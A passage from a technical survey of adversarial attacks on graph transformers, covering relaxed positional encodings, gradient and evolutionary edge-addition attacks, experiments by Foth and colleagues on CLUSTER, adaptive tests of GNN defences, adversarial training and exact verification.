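The relaxed model still breaks the agreement principle. When edge 1-5 is fully added, it computes a second eigenvalue of 0.452, while the victim computes 0.423. The two agree exactly only on the clean graph, and the error tends to grow as the attacker adds edges.

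The eigenvector formula also sums over the whole spectrum, even when the victim model keeps only the eigenvectors of the ten smallest eigenvalues. In the example, the whole change in the second eigenvector comes from the eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1.5 and 1.629. An attacker that computed only the three smallest eigenvalues to save time would conclude that the second eigenvector doesn't change. The attack therefore starts with a full eigendecomposition of the clean graph, which it can reuse in every later step.

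Small eigengaps are a more serious weakness, because the formula divides by them. Suppose two eigenvalues are 0.01 apart and $u_i^\top\,\delta L\,u_k$ is 0.05. The formula then adds five times the neighbouring eigenvector to $u_k$. If only these two eigenvectors are involved, the true new vector has length 1, and its coefficient on the neighbour is about 0.67. Gaps of this size are common even in small graphs. With 117 nodes, as in CLUSTER, the average gap is at most 0.017.

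#### Repeated eigenvalues

If two eigenvalues are equal, the formula divides by zero. Bamieh shows that the expansion still works with the right eigenvectors of the unchanged matrix, and that the change to the matrix determines which ones are right. Foth and colleagues turn this into a procedure. Let the columns of $\hat U$ be whatever eigenvectors the program returned for the repeated eigenvalue.

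1. Compute the small matrix $\hat U^\top\,\delta L\,\hat U$, which has one row and one column for each copy of the eigenvalue.
2. Find its eigenvectors and put them in the columns of a matrix $Q$.
3. Use $\hat U Q$ in place of $\hat U$, and leave out of the sum all pairs with equal eigenvalues.

In the example graph, suppose the program returns one eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1.5 that lives on nodes 1 and 2 and another that lives on nodes 5 and 6. For a whole edge 1-5, the small matrix is

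$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.092 & -0.167 \\ -0.167 & -0.092 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are −0.258 and 0.075, which give the estimates 1.242 and 1.575 in the table. Its eigenvectors mix the two original ones in equal parts. An attacker that skipped the rotation would use the diagonal entries, estimate 1.408 for both eigenvalues, and miss the split.

The procedure makes the encodings continuous as the graph moves in a straight line from the clean version to one particular changed version. Foth and colleagues claim no more than that, and the example shows why. Each of the program's two eigenvectors is nonzero on only one pair of nodes, and edge 1-4 touches only one of those pairs, so it leaves the eigenvectors unmixed. A tiny weight on 1-4 gives node 1 coordinates near 0.707 and 0, while a tiny weight on 1-5 gives it coordinates near 0.5 and 0.5. No choice of eigenvectors for the clean graph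 fits both edges, so if the model processes each coordinate separately, its output can jump at the clean graph, where the attack begins.

Rounding errors make repeated eigenvalues differ in the last few digits, so the attacker has to treat eigenvalues within some tolerance of each other as equal. Otherwise, the formula will divide by a number like $10^{-15}$.

#### Separating the eigenvalues instead

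Alternatively, the attacker can recompute the fractional graph's eigendecomposition at every step and use automatic differentiation to get gradients through it. This works only if no eigenvalue repeats. *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* adds a little random noise to the adjacency matrix to separate repeated eigenvalues.

Noise usually separates the eigenvalues but doesn't guarantee it, and it also changes the eigenvectors. Foth and colleagues propose the smallest change that leaves every eigenvector as it is and moves only the eigenvalues. They look for offsets $o_1, \ldots, o_n$ that solve

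$$\min_o\ \tfrac12 \sum_i o_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\lambda_{i+1} + o_{i+1}) - (\lambda_i + o_i) \geq \varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, and then decompose $\tilde L + U\,\mathrm{diag}(o)\,U^\top$, where $U$ and the $\lambda_i$ now belong to the current Laplacian $\tilde L$. In the clean example graph, this moves the two eigenvalues of 1.5 to 1.49995 and 1.50005. The second decomposition is necessary only when two eigenvalues are too close.

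With this method, the relaxed model approximates the victim model much more closely because it uses the current graph's eigenvectors instead of extrapolating from the clean graph. The eigenvectors' signs can flip between steps, so the attacker has to align them.

The gradients are also now finite but still unreliable. The derivative of an eigenvector still involves dividing by the gap, which may now be $10^{-4}$. If the program returns the two unmixed eigenvectors in the example, the gradient for edge 1-5 implies that each will change by 2,500 times the other, which is more than any unit vector can change. If the model uses these eigenvectors, such a term can outweigh the rest of the gradient and lead the attacker to choose edges that only rotate a basis. In the ablation tests on SAN, the two methods worked about equally well.

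They differ more in running time, because the first-order method decomposes one graph, whereas backpropagation needs a decomposition in every step. *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* suggests a compromise. The paper's attack tries to move the eigenvalues as far as possible, and its faster version tracks only the 128 smallest and 64 largest. It updates them with a first-order formula and recomputes them exactly every ten steps. On Cora, this cut the running time from 213 to 75 seconds. The GCN's error rate rose from 18.4% on the clean graph to 21.2% with the faster version and 22.0% with the exact one.

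An attacker could refresh eigenvectors on the same schedule. The experiment doesn't test this, because the attack differentiates only the eigenvalues, whose derivatives don't involve the gap between eigenvalues.

### The complete attack

Foth and colleagues combine their relaxations with PR-BCD. Most of their attacks flip edges anywhere in the graph or inject nodes, but a smaller set of candidate edges is enough to restrict the attack to additions at one target. The attacker knows the trained weights, which stay fixed, and proceeds as follows.

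1. List the permitted new neighbours $C_t$ of the target $t$. On a graph of a few thousand nodes, use all of them; on a much larger one, draw a random block.
2. Build the relaxed model and check it. On the clean graph and on a few graphs with random whole edges, its output should match the victim's, apart from the error of the first-order formulas if it uses them.
3. For Laplacian encodings, decompose the clean Laplacian and store all eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
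4. Give every candidate $w$ a weight $p_w$ of zero, or the smallest positive value that keeps the logarithms finite.
5. Set the entries $A_{tw}$ and $A_{wt}$ to $p_w$ and recompute the relaxed encodings from this matrix. Depending on the victim, these are the interpolated degree vectors and distance biases, the random-walk matrices, or the estimated eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
6. Run the relaxed model and calculate the loss $\tanh(-m_t)$, where $m_t$ is the target's margin.
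7. Backpropagate to every $p_w$, both through the layers that use edges directly and through the encodings.
8. Take a gradient step and project the weights onto the budget. When working with blocks, replace candidates whose weight has fallen to zero.
9. Repeat steps 5 to 8, for example 125 times.
10. Draw graphs with whole edges, including each edge with probability $p_w$, and discard those with more than $\Delta$ additions.
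11. For each remaining graph, compute the encodings from scratch with the victim's own preprocessing code, run the original victim and record the margin.
12. Return the graph with the lowest margin. The attack succeeds if this margin is below zero.

Step 7 distinguishes this attack from one that only updates the encodings. If the code recomputes the encodings and then treats them as constants, the model's output is correct, but the gradient misses every effect that passes through the encodings. For a Graphormer without edge features, that gradient would be zero.

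Step 11 computes the final margin with the real victim on a real graph, so errors in the relaxation can't produce a false success. An imprecise eigenvector or a flat distance bias can still lead the attacker to poor edges, but these errors can only make the model look more robust than it is. For victims that use eigenvectors, the attacker should also repeat the check with several sign patterns.

The sampling in step 10 needs care because, as *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) points out, the projection enforces the budget only on average. If the budget is five edges and the weights are spread thinly over many candidates, about 38% of the draws will exceed the budget, and only about 18% will use exactly five edges. Of the 20 graphs that Foth and colleagues draw, three or four would use the full budget. Testing the graph with the $\Delta$ highest-weighted edges as well takes only one more run.

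Running the attack from several starting points is also worthwhile, particularly against Graphormer. If some runs start with a few random candidate edges at full weight, the distance biases for those edges have gradients from the first step, so the attacker can learn whether to keep those edges. The distance gradient for every other candidate is still zero until its weight passes the threshold.

According to Foth and colleagues, none of the relaxations changes how the victim's running time grows with graph size. But fractional edges make the graph denser during the attack, which slows the shortest-path search and the local attention. The effect is small when edges are added at one target, because the candidates add at most one edge per node.

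### Searching without gradients

An attacker can avoid relaxations by computing the encodings of discrete candidate graphs and comparing the victim model's margins on them, as the evolutionary search EvA does. This search needs no interpolated degrees, has no flat region for distances and never divides by an eigengap. If adding an edge reduces a distance from 3 to 1, the change appears in the first candidate graph that contains the edge.

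The gradient attack needs fewer model runs than an evolutionary search. It takes 125 forward and backward passes and 20 exact checks, while an evolutionary search with 100 candidates and 50 generations takes 5,000 runs, each with its own encodings.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues reduce this burden by joining many candidate graphs into one large graph with disconnected parts, so that a single forward pass evaluates them all. This doesn't affect message-passing networks, since no edge links the parts. In a graph transformer, however, global attention would let the nodes of one candidate graph attend to those of all the others, so the attacker has to mask the attention between them. The joint Laplacian would also have many nearly equal eigenvalues, since the candidate graphs differ in only a few edges. The attacker therefore has to compute each graph's encodings separately, and the eigendecompositions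 remain the slow part.

Foth and colleagues justify their gradient approach by noting that gradient attacks have usually been the strongest against graph networks. EvA's results on message-passing networks weaken that argument, since it beat PR-BCD on single targets whenever the budget was two edges or more. The only gradient-free method that Foth and colleagues ran on the transformers was a random search, which tried as many graphs as the gradient attack had model evaluations and kept the best. An evolutionary search uses the results of earlier candidates to choose new ones, so the gradient attack could beat random search and still lose to an evolutionary one.

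The two approaches also combine well, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues mention hybrids of gradient and evolutionary search as a possible next step. Against a graph transformer, the attacker could use the sampled graphs from step 10 as the first population, then run a search that adds and removes edges and evaluates each graph with exact encodings. The gradient attack would narrow thousands of candidates to a few dozen, and the search could then find edges that the relaxation had scored too low.

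## How well recomputing attacks work on graph transformers

Nearly all the measurements of whether the relaxations help an attacker find better edges come from one group. Foth and colleagues first attacked Graphormer, GRIT and SAN in a workshop paper, *Relaxing Graph Transformers for Adversarial Attacks* (2024). The journal version, which appeared in October 2025, added GPS, Polynormer and attacks on single targets. None of their experiments limits the attacker to adding edges at the target, so they are indirect evidence about that attack.

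### The CLUSTER experiments

CLUSTER is the study's only node-classification benchmark. Its synthetic graphs have six clusters and an average of 117 nodes, and the probability of an edge between two nodes depends on their clusters. One node per cluster is labeled, and the model must predict the cluster of every other node. The victim model is trained on 10,000 graphs and tested on different ones, so it must compute new encodings for every test graph.

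Foth and colleagues attacked the first 50 test graphs and averaged the results over four random seeds. Each attack used the tanh margin, with the 125 steps and 20 sampled graphs mentioned earlier. The block size of 20,000 candidate pairs hardly matters here, because an average graph has only about 6,800. Attacking one graph took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

Foth and colleagues compared the gradient attack with two baselines: the random search from the previous section, and a transfer attack that tested the victim on graphs changed by attacks on other models. At each budget, they report the transfer result from the source model whose graphs did the most damage, so this baseline is stronger than a transfer from one surrogate chosen in advance.

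The published results include standard deviations for everything except accuracy on clean graphs, so the four seeds seem to be repeated attacks on a single trained model. If so, the standard deviations don't account for differences between training runs or for the choice of 50 graphs.

### Attacks on a single target

In the single-target tests, the attacker could change 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.9%, 1.4% or 2% of the graph's edges, or an average of 4, 10, 18, 28 or 40 edges. Foth and colleagues call a budget small to moderate if it is at most half the number of the target's neighbours, and large if it is between half and the full number. They warn that changing more edges than that is likely to alter the target's true class. The average node has about 34 neighbours, so the results for 4 and 10 changes, the only small to moderate budgets for such a node, are the most informative.

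They used two rules for which edges the attacker may change. For an unlabelled target in an average graph, the rules work out roughly as follows:

| Permitted changes | Pairs the attacker may change | Of these, pairs that include the target | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair without a labelled node | 6,100 | 110 | random search |
| Any pair that includes a neighbour of the target | 3,400 | 34 | Nettack |

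Under the first rule, the gradient attack did much better than random search on the transformers, by a margin similar to PR-BCD's over random search on a GCN. This is encouraging for the relaxations, because a GCN can process fractional edges without a relaxation.

The second rule exists because Nettack's threat model specifies which nodes the attacker controls and cannot exclude edges at the labelled nodes. Foth and colleagues made the target's neighbours the attacker nodes and gave their own attack the same permitted changes. Read literally, the rule lets the attacker delete edges at the target but not add any, because a new edge would join the target to a node that is not yet a neighbour, so neither end would be an attacker node. Under this reading, every permitted addition is an influencer edge. The attacker could add edges at the target only if the neighbourhood also included the target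 itself, which is not the usual definition.

With 4 or 10 changes, the gradient attack beat Nettack on every transformer, by what Foth and colleagues call large margins. With larger budgets, the gradient attack still beat Nettack on GRIT and GPS, but Nettack did well against SAN and Polynormer. The researchers note that attacks transfer easily between models on CLUSTER, which helps any attack that uses a surrogate.

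Error in the first-order estimate of the eigenvectors, which tends to grow as the attacker makes more changes, could explain the result on SAN. However, the gradient attack kept its lead on GPS, which uses the same kind of encodings, and Polynormer has no encodings to estimate. Another possible cause is how the attack relaxes attention. SAN and Polynormer both compute attention over linked nodes, and the attack uses the same formula to relax it in both. The experiments don't test whether this is the cause.

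The gradient attack's lead over Nettack also doesn't show how much an attacker gains from recomputing encodings, because the gradient attack knows the victim's weights and architecture too, while Nettack knows neither. Separating these advantages requires comparing attacks that differ in only one of them.

### What the encoding gradients contribute

The ablations come closer to this. Foth and colleagues switched individual gradients off and repeated the attack with a budget of 1% of the edges, or about 20 changes per graph. These were global attacks, which try to lower the accuracy over all nodes. In one version the attacker could change any edge, and in the other it could not touch edges at the labelled nodes. The table gives the accuracy after the attack:

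| Model (clean accuracy) | Gradients the attacker used | Any edge | Labelled nodes protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT (78.98%) | random walks and degree | 44.07% | 65.25% |
| | random walks only | 46.27% | 65.70% |
| | degree only | 49.51% | 66.49% |
| | none (random search) | 69.13% | 72.25% |
| Graphormer (77.89%) | degree and distance | 52.61% | 60.00% |
| | degree only | 46.78% | 68.45% |
| | distance only | 50.81% | 60.66% |
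| | none (random search) | 66.52% | 70.29% |
| SAN (76.12%) | attention and eigenvectors | 53.95% | 63.27% |
| | attention only | 53.87% | 63.20% |
| | eigenvectors only | 57.12% | 67.22% |
| | none (random search) | 65.70% | 68.86% |

The labelled nodes explain much of the damage in the "any edge" column. About 20 edge changes lowered GRIT's accuracy by 35 percentage points, which is about 41 nodes in an average graph, or roughly two whole clusters. Only the labelled node connects a cluster to its name, so an attacker who makes that node look like part of another cluster can cause the model to misclassify the cluster's other nodes. When Foth and colleagues inspected the changes by hand, most involved labelled nodes. They describe this as a natural fragility of the data, and added the protected version to avoid it. In that version, the same budget made GRIT misclassify only about 16 more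 nodes.

The ranking of the models by fragility also depends on this rule. Under the strongest attack on each model, GRIT was the most fragile and SAN the least when the attacker could change any edge. When the labelled nodes were protected, Graphormer was the most fragile and GRIT the least. Neither column is a sound basis for recommending one encoding over another.

#### GRIT

Using the gradient through the random-walk encodings lowered GRIT's accuracy by another 5.4 points when the attacker could change any edge, and by another 1.2 points when the labelled nodes were off limits. Without that gradient, the attacker could still use the gradient through the degree, which rescales GRIT's node vectors in every layer. The degree gradient alone gave the attacker about four fifths of the full attack's lead over random search in both settings.

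This is surprising, because a degree gradient contains very little information. If $g_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the degree of node $i$, then the gradient for the edge between $i$ and $j$ is simply

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i + g_j.$$

It shows which nodes should gain or lose edges, but not which pairs of nodes to connect or disconnect. For additions at a single target, it has the same weakness as the gradient through Graphormer's degree vectors, because only $g_w$ differs between the candidates $w$.

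On CLUSTER, an attack's success may depend mostly on choosing the right nodes. If the loss is most sensitive to the degrees of the labelled nodes, the degree gradient identifies those nodes for the attacker. But that can't explain why the degree gradient did nearly as well with the labelled nodes protected.

Foth and colleagues conclude that an attacker can skip the gradient through the random-walk encodings and still get a strong attack, which could greatly reduce computation on larger graphs.

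#### Graphormer

Graphormer gives the attacker only two gradients, one through the degree encoding and one through the distance encoding, so the encodings account for the attack's entire advantage over random search. When every edge was available, the degree gradient alone gave the strongest attack. When the labelled nodes were protected, the degree gradient barely beat random search, while the distance gradient lowered accuracy by almost ten points more than random search did.

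This pattern fits the formula above better than GRIT's results do. Once the attacker can no longer attack the labelled nodes, it has to find the right pairs, and only the distances help with that. An attacker who adds edges at one target also has to choose between pairs. But the ablation also allowed deletions, which, unlike additions, have a distance gradient from the start, so the distance gradient's success may come largely from deletions.

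When the attacker could change any edge, using both gradients was 5.8 points worse than using the degree gradient alone. Foth and colleagues suggest that different relaxations steer the search towards different changes, and they recommend trying each separately and keeping the strongest result. According to the workshop version, however, all attacks outside the ablations used every relaxation at once, so the standard attack makes Graphormer look almost six points more robust in this setting than it is.

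#### SAN

For SAN, adding the encoding gradient to the gradient through the attention made no measurable difference. The attack reached 53.95% with the encoding gradient and 53.87% without it, and the protected version also showed no measurable difference. On its own, the eigenvector gradient did beat random search by 8.6 points when every edge was available.

The reason may be that SAN relies mostly on direct links. With the setting used on CLUSTER, the nodes linked to a given node together receive 91% of its main attention. The edges that disrupt attention may also disrupt the encodings, in which case an attacker who follows the attention gradient already gets much of the effect on the encodings. A poor approximation of the eigenvectors is probably not the reason. When Foth and colleagues backpropagated through the eigendecomposition instead of using the first-order formulas, the eigenvector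 gradient alone gave 55.1% and 67.3%, and combining it with the attention gradient gave 54.4% and 62.9%.

### An omitted gradient is not a stale encoding

The SAN ablations don't show that an attack can skip recomputing the encodings. Omitting a gradient affects only how the attacker searches. The final accuracy still comes from running the victim on the changed graph, with encodings recomputed for that graph. Using stale encodings changes the victim's output and therefore the measured accuracy.

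In the earlier example that combines a GCN score with an eigenvector entry, adding edge 1-5 succeeds but appears to fail in a test with stale encodings. An attacker who ignores the gradient through the eigenvector would still choose this edge or the equivalent 1-6, because the GCN part favours them. A final check with recomputed encodings would then correctly record the success.

The Graphormer rows in the table confirm that the final check used recomputed encodings. Random search, which uses no gradients, lowered the accuracy from 77.89% to 66.52%. With stale encodings, Graphormer's output could not have changed, and its accuracy would be 77.89% in every row.

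The ablations therefore measure how much an attacker loses by searching with incomplete gradients, not how far a test with stale positional encodings would misjudge SAN or GRIT. That error could be large even where the encoding gradient adds nothing to the search.

### Transfer between models

An attacker who can find good edges on a GCN and apply them to a transformer has little need for relaxations. This worked well on CLUSTER, where Foth and colleagues found no significant difference in strength between the gradient attacks and the best transfer attacks, which were sometimes stronger. The sources for the CLUSTER transfer attacks also included two other message-passing networks, GAT and its successor GATv2. Foth and colleagues think transfer worked because the task leads every attack to change edges at the labelled nodes. The search is also easier on a GCN because it has fewer components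 that are hard to differentiate.

In this setting, an attacker who recomputes the encodings only for the final check loses very little. This may not hold for harder tasks. In the journal version, how well attacks transferred depended on the dataset. Foth and colleagues name Graphormer and GRIT as models that transfer well in some cases, but report poor transfer from GPS to Graphormer. That poor transfer is plausible because GPS passes messages along edges and reads eigenvectors, while Graphormer does neither, so the best edges for attacking one may have little effect on the other.

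### Transformers and message-passing networks

On CLUSTER, robustness varied little between the transformers and the message-passing networks. But CLUSTER is a poor test of whether global attention and positional encodings make a difference to an attacker, because a GCN's predictions there can also depend on the whole graph. The GCN in these tests had 16 layers, and with 34 neighbours per node, nearly every node is within two steps of every other. On a sparse graph with thousands of nodes, a two-layer GCN would ignore most of the edges that affect a transformer's encodings.

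The transformers may also be less robust than the GCN even when their accuracy after an attack is similar. The attack on the GCN uses the victim's exact gradients, whereas the attacks on most of the transformers rely on approximations or have flat regions, and Graphormer's results show that an unlucky combination of gradients can hide several points of vulnerability. Foth and colleagues conclude that neither family is clearly more robust.

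Their graph-classification results vary much more. The two datasets contain retweet trees for political and celebrity news. The model decides whether a story is fake, and the attacker attaches real users from other trees. With a budget of 10%, the strongest attack in the ablations lowered GRIT's accuracy on political news from 98.0% to 34.5%, compared with 76.0% for random search. It lowered Graphormer's accuracy on celebrity news from 98.0% to 38.0%, compared with 61.5% for random search. Each model lost less accuracy on the other dataset, with GRIT falling from 84.0% to 73.5% on celebrity news and Graphormer from 92.0% to 66.5% on political news. In the workshop version, the GCN was considerably more robust than the transformers on these tasks. Gradient attacks were less effective against SAN. On celebrity news, the best of them left its accuracy at 89.5%, while random search left it at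 87.5%. Foth and colleagues suspect that the first-order eigenvector formulas break down when the attacker injects nodes, and on political news, leaving them out did strengthen the attack, reducing accuracy to 77.5% instead of 83.5%. With only 50 test graphs, each graph is worth two percentage points, so small differences mean little.

### Experiments that would fill the gaps

The most direct test of an edge-addition attack would compare the gradient attack with an exhaustive greedy search, which needs no relaxation. The search is feasible on CLUSTER, where a target in an average graph has about 82 possible new neighbours. With both attacks restricted to these candidates, the comparison would show how many successful edges the gradient attack misses because of its relaxations, and whether the distance gradient helps an attacker who can't delete edges.

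Measuring the error from stale encodings would take even less work. After each attack, one could run the victim model once more on the changed graph with the clean graph's encodings, then compare that margin with the one under recomputed encodings. A fair comparison would also include attacks that searched with stale encodings, since they may add different edges.

Foth and colleagues left out the larger graphs that most robustness studies use, because most of their transformers compute attention between all pairs of nodes. The node classification results therefore all come from small, dense, artificial graphs. Social networks and citation graphs are sparse, and most of their nodes are far from any given target. In such graphs, one added edge can shorten many paths, and narrow gaps between eigenvalues are hard to avoid, so the encodings could matter more to an attacker than they did on CLUSTER.

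## How defences hold up when the attacker recomputes everything

For years, most researchers who proposed a defence for graph neural networks tested it with edges that an attack such as Nettack had chosen against an ordinary GCN. They usually reported good results, but the attacker didn't know about the defence, so these tests only show that it stops edges aimed at another model. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022) repeated the tests with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the model, its weights and every defensive step.

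The researchers surveyed 49 published defences and chose seven before running any experiments, mostly by taking a highly cited one from each category. They also tuned the defences' settings to make them as robust as possible. Most of the defences needed their own changes to the attack:

| Defence | How it works | What the adaptive attacker did |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features | considered only edges that survive the filter |
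| SVD-GCN | replaces the graph with a low-rank approximation | estimated how much of each edge survives |
| ProGNN | learns a cleaned graph together with the weights | attacked several models trained from different random seeds |
| GNNGuard | reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer | kept the gradients of edges below the filter's threshold |
| RGCN | gives less weight to features with high variance | used ordinary gradients |
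| GRAND | trains on copies with randomly deleted features | fixed the random seed and started from edges found against ProGNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | replaces the average over neighbours with a soft median | changed the median so that every possible edge had a gradient |

They measured robustness as the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. For attacks on the whole graph, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, because below that level discarding the graph works better. Robustness was 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under transferred ones. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN under attacks on the whole graph, and most of the others did hardly any better.

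The strongest attack on a single target was usually an exhaustive greedy search, which ran the defended model on every possible edge change at the target or its neighbours. This search works as an adaptive attack on any model without modification.

### The collapse of SVD-GCN

A singular value decomposition writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. SVD-GCN keeps only the $r$ strongest patterns and passes the result to a GCN. Its designers had noticed that Nettack's edges mostly affect the weak patterns, and discarding those patterns removes much of the edges' effect.

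SVD-GCN's low-rank step poses the same problem as a positional encoding. The model computes the low-rank matrix from the whole graph, so a fair test has to recompute it after every added edge. If the test didn't, SVD-GCN would look perfectly robust, just as Graphormer does when its encodings aren't recomputed. Gradients through the singular value decomposition are also unstable.

The adaptive attack avoids these gradients as follows.

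1. Decompose the clean matrix $A$ and take the vectors $v_1, \ldots, v_r$ that the defence keeps. Compute $P = \sum_k v_k v_k^\top$, which projects onto them.
2. Read off the diagonal entry $P_{jj}$ for each node. It lies between 0 and 1 and estimates how much of a change at node $j$ survives the low-rank step.
3. Give each possible edge the weight $W_{ij} = (P_{ii} + P_{jj})/2$.
4. Replace the low-rank step with

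$$\mathrm{LRA}(A + \delta A) \approx \mathrm{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W,$$

where $\mathrm{LRA}$ is the low-rank approximation, $\delta A$ is the attacker's change and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. This expression has simple gradients.

5. Choose edges with any gradient attack, then test them on the real defence with the low-rank step recomputed.

Suppose the defence keeps three of the six patterns in the six-node graph. $P_{jj}$ is then 0.75 for nodes 3 and 4 and 0.375 for the others, so edge 1-4 keeps about 56% of its weight and edge 1-5 about 38%. The GCN behind the filter is more sensitive to 1-5, with a gradient of 0.61 compared with 0.44. But multiplying each gradient by the fraction of weight kept puts 1-4 slightly ahead, at 0.25 compared with 0.23, although 1-4 was clearly the worst choice against the plain GCN.

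The attacks on real graphs followed the same pattern. Edges to high-degree nodes were particularly effective against SVD-GCN, whereas attacks on ordinary GCNs favour low-degree nodes. On Cora-ML, attacks on the whole graph that changed at most 5% of the edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% or 9%, depending on when the attack took place. Random guessing among the seven classes would give about 14%.

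Like the first-order attack on Laplacian encodings, this attack decomposes the clean matrix once and approximates the rest. But it assumes that the eigenvectors keep roughly the same direction, while the attack on encodings has to estimate how they move. That assumption held well enough in practice. SVD-GCN is also an easier case because $P$ doesn't depend on the eigenvectors' signs. A transformer such as SAN uses each eigenvector's entries separately, so it is sensitive to changes in the eigenvectors that leave $P$ unchanged.

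The SVD-GCN paper had tested its own adaptive attack, which took the edges chosen by Nettack and replaced the strongest patterns in the change with those of the clean graph. The resulting matrix had fractional edges almost everywhere, which no real attacker could create, yet it did less damage than the later attack. A weak adaptive attack can therefore be as misleading as a transferred one. The later attack took about three days to develop, whereas the first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour.

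### A reusable set of attacked graphs

The same researchers published the changed graphs from their strongest attacks as a quick test for new defences. A developer can run the defended model on these graphs without computing gradients or designing a new attack. If even one graph removes the supposed gain in robustness, the defence has failed. For a graph transformer, the developer would have to compute new encodings for every graph.

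Passing the test proves much less than failing it. When the researchers tried each model's attacks on the other models, the attack designed for a given model was the strongest against it in 15 of 16 cases. They also note that SVD-GCN would partly pass if the test left out the graphs designed to attack it.

The set is even less conclusive for graph transformers. The researchers designed these attacks for models with two steps of message passing, so the search did not favour edges that change distances or eigenvectors across the whole graph. Many of the attacks also delete edges, which worked especially well against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. Foth and colleagues suggest using the changed graphs from their attacks on five transformers in the same way, as a first check before designing an attack on a new architecture.

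### Adversarial training for graph transformers

Foth and colleagues found only one earlier paper on the robustness of graph transformers, a 2024 proposal for a defence with transformer-inspired components. Its tests were not adaptive because they used transferred poisoning attacks.

Foth and colleagues instead tried adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked graphs. Finding a strong attack takes many steps, and repeating all of them before every weight update would be very slow. They therefore adapted "free" adversarial training, a method from image classification that alternates between attack steps and weight updates on the same batch of graphs.

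1. Start with an empty perturbation for every graph in the batch.
2. For each graph, take one step of PR-BCD on the relaxed model. This updates the probability of each possible change.
3. Sample a discrete graph from these probabilities.
4. Compute the positional encodings of the sampled graph from scratch, run the original model on it and calculate the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights.
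5. Average these gradients over the batch and update the weights once.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on the same batch $k$ times, carrying the perturbations over from one round to the next, then move on to a new batch.

The attack becomes stronger over the $k$ rounds, while the model adapts to it. To avoid training for $k$ times as long, the method makes only $1/k$ as many passes through the data.

The original image method gets both updates from a single backward pass. Foth and colleagues need two passes because the attack and the training can use different losses, and the attack works on fractional edges while the model trains on whole ones. Training on whole edges means the model learns only from graphs it could receive.

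This takes a lot of computation. The attack steps and the encodings are hard to run in parallel, so the program processes the graphs in a batch one at a time. Foth and colleagues estimate that it needs at least $2|\mathcal{B}|$ times as many model evaluations as normal training, where $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of graphs in a batch. With 32 graphs, that is at least 64 times as many.

Adversarial training also has to recompute the positional encodings each round, whereas normal training computes them once and stores them. For the 10,000 training graphs in CLUSTER, 100 rounds would need a million sets of encodings instead of 10,000.

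#### Graphormer and the GCN

Foth and colleagues compared adversarially trained versions of Graphormer and a GCN on the two fake-news datasets. The GCN hardly benefited from the training, but Graphormer, one of the most fragile models after normal training, became much more robust and overtook the GCN by a wide margin. The relaxed attack is adaptive for these models too, since adversarial training changes a model's weights but not its architecture.

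The task was again graph classification with injected nodes, so the result is only indirect evidence about adding edges to one existing node. The political dataset is also small, with 314 graphs, about 63 of them for training.

The gradient through the encodings contributed little to node injection. With a budget of 10% on political news, an attacker who used only the gradient through each node's probability of being in the graph lowered a normally trained Graphormer's accuracy to 66.5%. Adding the degree and distance gradients gave an accuracy of 67.0%, and using only the degree and distance gradients gave 80.5%. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether adversarial training protects against edges that an attacker picks for their effect on encodings.

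#### Why attention may help

In a GCN, node degrees determine how much weight each neighbour gets. If an attacker links node 1 to node 5 in the six-node graph, the surrogate from the earlier example gives node 5 a weight of 0.125. Training can't change that weight, only how the model uses the features that arrive. A transformer can learn to give little attention to a node whose content doesn't fit, even if the node is linked by an edge or a short distance away.

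Foth and colleagues' explanation fits an earlier finding by Gosch and colleagues that adversarial training helped message-passing networks much more when the network could learn how to weight messages. However, the comparison doesn't isolate attention, since on political news Graphormer also had six layers and the GCN had two. Training a network such as GAT, which has learned neighbour weights but no global attention or encodings, would show which of these differences matters.

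### Exact verification of added edges

Unlike a failed attack, a certificate proves that a prediction is safe against every attack within the budget, including adaptive attacks that nobody has invented yet.

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents Roblight, a tool that searches for such a proof. It marks every edge the attacker may change as "unknown" and then proceeds as follows.

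1. Run the model on the permitted graph closest to the original. If the prediction is wrong, the tool has found an attack and stops.
2. Calculate a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network, layer by layer, that hold however the unknown edges turn out.
3. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, no attack exists in this branch. (The paper prints this condition the wrong way round.)
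4. Otherwise, pick an unknown edge and create two cases, one in which it exists and one in which it doesn't. The case that differs from the original graph uses up one unit of the budget. Repeat from step 1 for each case.

The budget makes the bounds much tighter. With a budget of five edges, the bounds for a Cora-ML paper with three neighbours only need to allow for the five most harmful new neighbours, instead of all 2,806 possible ones at once.

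Certifying against edge additions at one target would require marking only the missing edges at that target as unknown. The experiments covered deletions alone and deletions combined with insertions. The tool accepts a global budget $\Delta$ for the whole graph and a local budget $\delta$ for each node, and can search for the largest $\Delta$ at which a prediction is safe.

The problem is NP-complete even for a fixed network, so the search can take exponential time. Lu and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per node and 600 seconds per graph classification, on a single processor thread. The test graphs included Cora and CiteSeer, with 2,708 and 3,312 nodes, and three web graphs with about 200 nodes each. Lu and colleagues report significantly better performance than tools that pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. They describe those tools as limited to very small networks of around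 three layers.

Roblight covers message-passing networks that combine neighbours by sum, maximum or mean. It doesn't support a GCN's degree-weighted sum or attention, so it doesn't cover any of the five transformers. Extending it to them would be difficult. Roblight saves time by updating only the nodes near a changed edge, which isn't possible with global attention. It would also need bounds on the encodings over all permitted graphs. These bounds are easy to compute for degrees, but the known bounds for eigenvectors are often too loose to be useful.

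### Randomised smoothing

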